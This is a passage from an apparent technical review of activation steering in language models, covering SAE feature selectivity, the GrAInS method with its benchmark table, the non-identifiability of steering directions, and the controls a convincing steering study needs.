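Even when a gradient is computed for a concept rather than an answer letter, the resulting vector can change other concepts. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, measured these side effects using generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. For each value, such as past tense or positive sentiment, they picked one sparse autoencoder feature, set it to five times its highest activation, and used classifiers on the model's last layer to measure the change in every concept.

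The researchers define a feature's selectivity as the size of the intended change divided by the summed sizes of the changes in other concepts. If steering changes the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2 and the log-odds of eight values of other concepts by 0.5 each, selectivity is 2/(8 × 0.5) = 0.5. When they picked the features whose activations correlated best with the labels, average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across two models and three kinds of autoencoder, so the total side effects were usually larger than the intended effect. Steering two features together changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, which shows that the side effects came from the individual features and not from interactions between them.

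A second version used the feature with the largest average activation times gradient, where the gradient came from the concept classifier's logit. The changes in log-odds were generally much larger, but selectivity was slightly lower, probably because this criterion favours a large effect on the target and doesn't account for effects on everything else. Suppose one feature moves the target by 4 and other concepts by a total of 10, while another moves them by 1 and 2. Gradient selection would favour the first feature, although its selectivity is 0.4 and the second's is 0.5. Subtracting a penalty for the gradients of other concepts could change the choice.

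The larger effects partly result from the method, since the researchers chose features by the gradient of a last-layer classifier and measured the results with a similar classifier. They did not measure selectivity on generated text.

### Choosing tokens by gradient

Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *GRAINS*, use gradients at an earlier stage, to decide which input tokens to build a vector from. Their method, GrAInS, works as follows:

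1. For each of 50 examples, take the log-probability of a preferred answer minus that of a worse one.
2. Use integrated gradients to score how much each input token contributes to this difference.
3. Mask the three tokens that most favour the preferred answer, and record how the last token's activation changes at every layer. Do the same for the three that most favour the worse answer.
4. Find the main direction of change for each group across the examples, and subtract the second direction from the first.
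5. While the model writes, add the resulting vector at every layer and position, then rescale each activation to its original length.

The gradient affects the vector only through the choice of tokens. The vector itself comes from differences between activations, as in the contrastive method.

The researchers compared GrAInS with other methods on three multiple-choice tests, which covered truthfulness, toxicity and faithfulness to a given text. The first two columns below give average accuracy on them, and the last gives Llama's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

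| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 51.1% | 55.5% | 69.3% |
| NL-ITI (steers attention heads) | 54.5% | 58.0% | 65.7% |
| ICV (steers with in-context vectors) | 55.8% | 58.8% | 69.2% |
| Contrastive vector | 57.6% | 59.7% | 51.5% |
| LoRA | 56.5% | 60.6% | 67.7% |
| GrAInS | 59.8% | 62.3% | 69.2% |

GrAInS had the best averages, but LoRA scored slightly higher on faithfulness with Qwen, 64.96% to 64.77%. Of the three models that also take images, GrAInS had the lowest hallucination rate on two, while LoRA and another steering method had lower rates on the third.

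When the researchers masked randomly chosen tokens as a control, Llama's average was 52.8%, compared with 55.4% for tokens chosen with ordinary gradients and 59.8% for those chosen with integrated gradients. This supports the use of gradients, since most of the improvement depends on which tokens the researchers mask. The rescaling in step 5 is at least part of the reason the loss on MMLU is small. Without it, Qwen's MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 70.7%, so a fairer comparison would rescale the activations for contrastive vectors too.

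Nguyen and colleagues tested the method beyond multiple choice, though they did not reassign answer labels. A vector built from one toxicity dataset lowered Qwen's toxicity score on a different set of prompts from 4.18 to 1.15, while a contrastive vector lowered it to 2.89. A preference for particular answer letters would not explain that result.

### Different directions with the same effect

Suppose a model's output depends only on the first coordinate of an activation. The steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 5) then have the same effect, though their cosine similarity is only 0.20. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, state the general case. If J is the Jacobian from the steered activation to the logits, and Jv₀ = 0, then

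J(v + v₀) = Jv

so adding any multiple of v₀ to v leaves the first-order effect unchanged. For a vector meant to work on many prompts, Jv₀ has to be zero on all of them, which is a much stronger condition than having such a direction on each prompt separately.

The experiments provide weaker support than the algebra suggests. Across two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness, adding random perpendicular vectors to a contrastive vector usually made little difference to classifiers' scores for the trait. Vectors from a second method had cosine similarities of −0.54 to 0.32 with the contrastive ones but led to similar scores. However, adding a perpendicular vector of equal length changed the logits 54% to 105% as much as the original steering had, so these vectors were clearly not in the null space, even where they barely changed the trait score. Similar scores are also weak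 evidence unless both vectors clearly change the trait, since two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) provides evidence that doesn't depend on the null space. A gradient search found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions all control refusal.

Finding many directions that work doesn't show that they work through different mechanisms. The more than 800 perpendicular vectors found for writing code may each contain a small component of the same effective direction. If they shared that direction equally, each unit vector's component along it would be at most about 0.035, because the squares of these components can't sum to more than 1. Whether that is enough to make the model write code depends on the length of the steering vectors and the model's sensitivity to that direction. Checking whether the vectors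 all cause the same change in a later layer would help to distinguish one mechanism from several.

For a single target and prompt, the gradient gives the direction of the shortest vector that produces a desired small change, but the model may not store the concept in that direction.

A successful steering test can support a claim such as "adding this vector makes the answers more honest". Calling the vector the model's representation of honesty would also require evidence that the model's own activations move along it as honesty varies, and that the model uses this variation. Steering alone doesn't provide that evidence. Some directions that researchers could read from activations had no effect when they steered along them.

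### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have changed a model's judgement or behaviour needs at least these controls:

- Relabelled answers, with the vector fixed beforehand. The unsteered model must also be able to follow the new labels. Its accuracy on NormBank was only 47% to 51%, where guessing gives 33%, so Gao and colleagues repeated the analysis on items that each model got right under all six assignments. The letter effect was still larger.
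- Open-ended generation, with judges who don't know which answers come from the steered model. AxBench, on which fitted vectors beat contrastive ones, scores written answers, so a preference for option letters can't explain that advantage.
- Held-out prompts that differ in content as well as wording. Gao and colleagues kept all contexts for the same setting and behaviour together, so that no such group appeared in both training and test data. Choosing the best layer, feature or strength should also use separate prompts.
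- Random vectors of equal norm, to show how much any push of that size would change the result. For a vector in output-sensitive directions, the random vectors should come from the same directions. In the NormBank experiment, such vectors changed the answer probabilities almost as much as the output-sensitive part of the contrastive vector, but had a letter effect of only 0.009, compared with 0.207.
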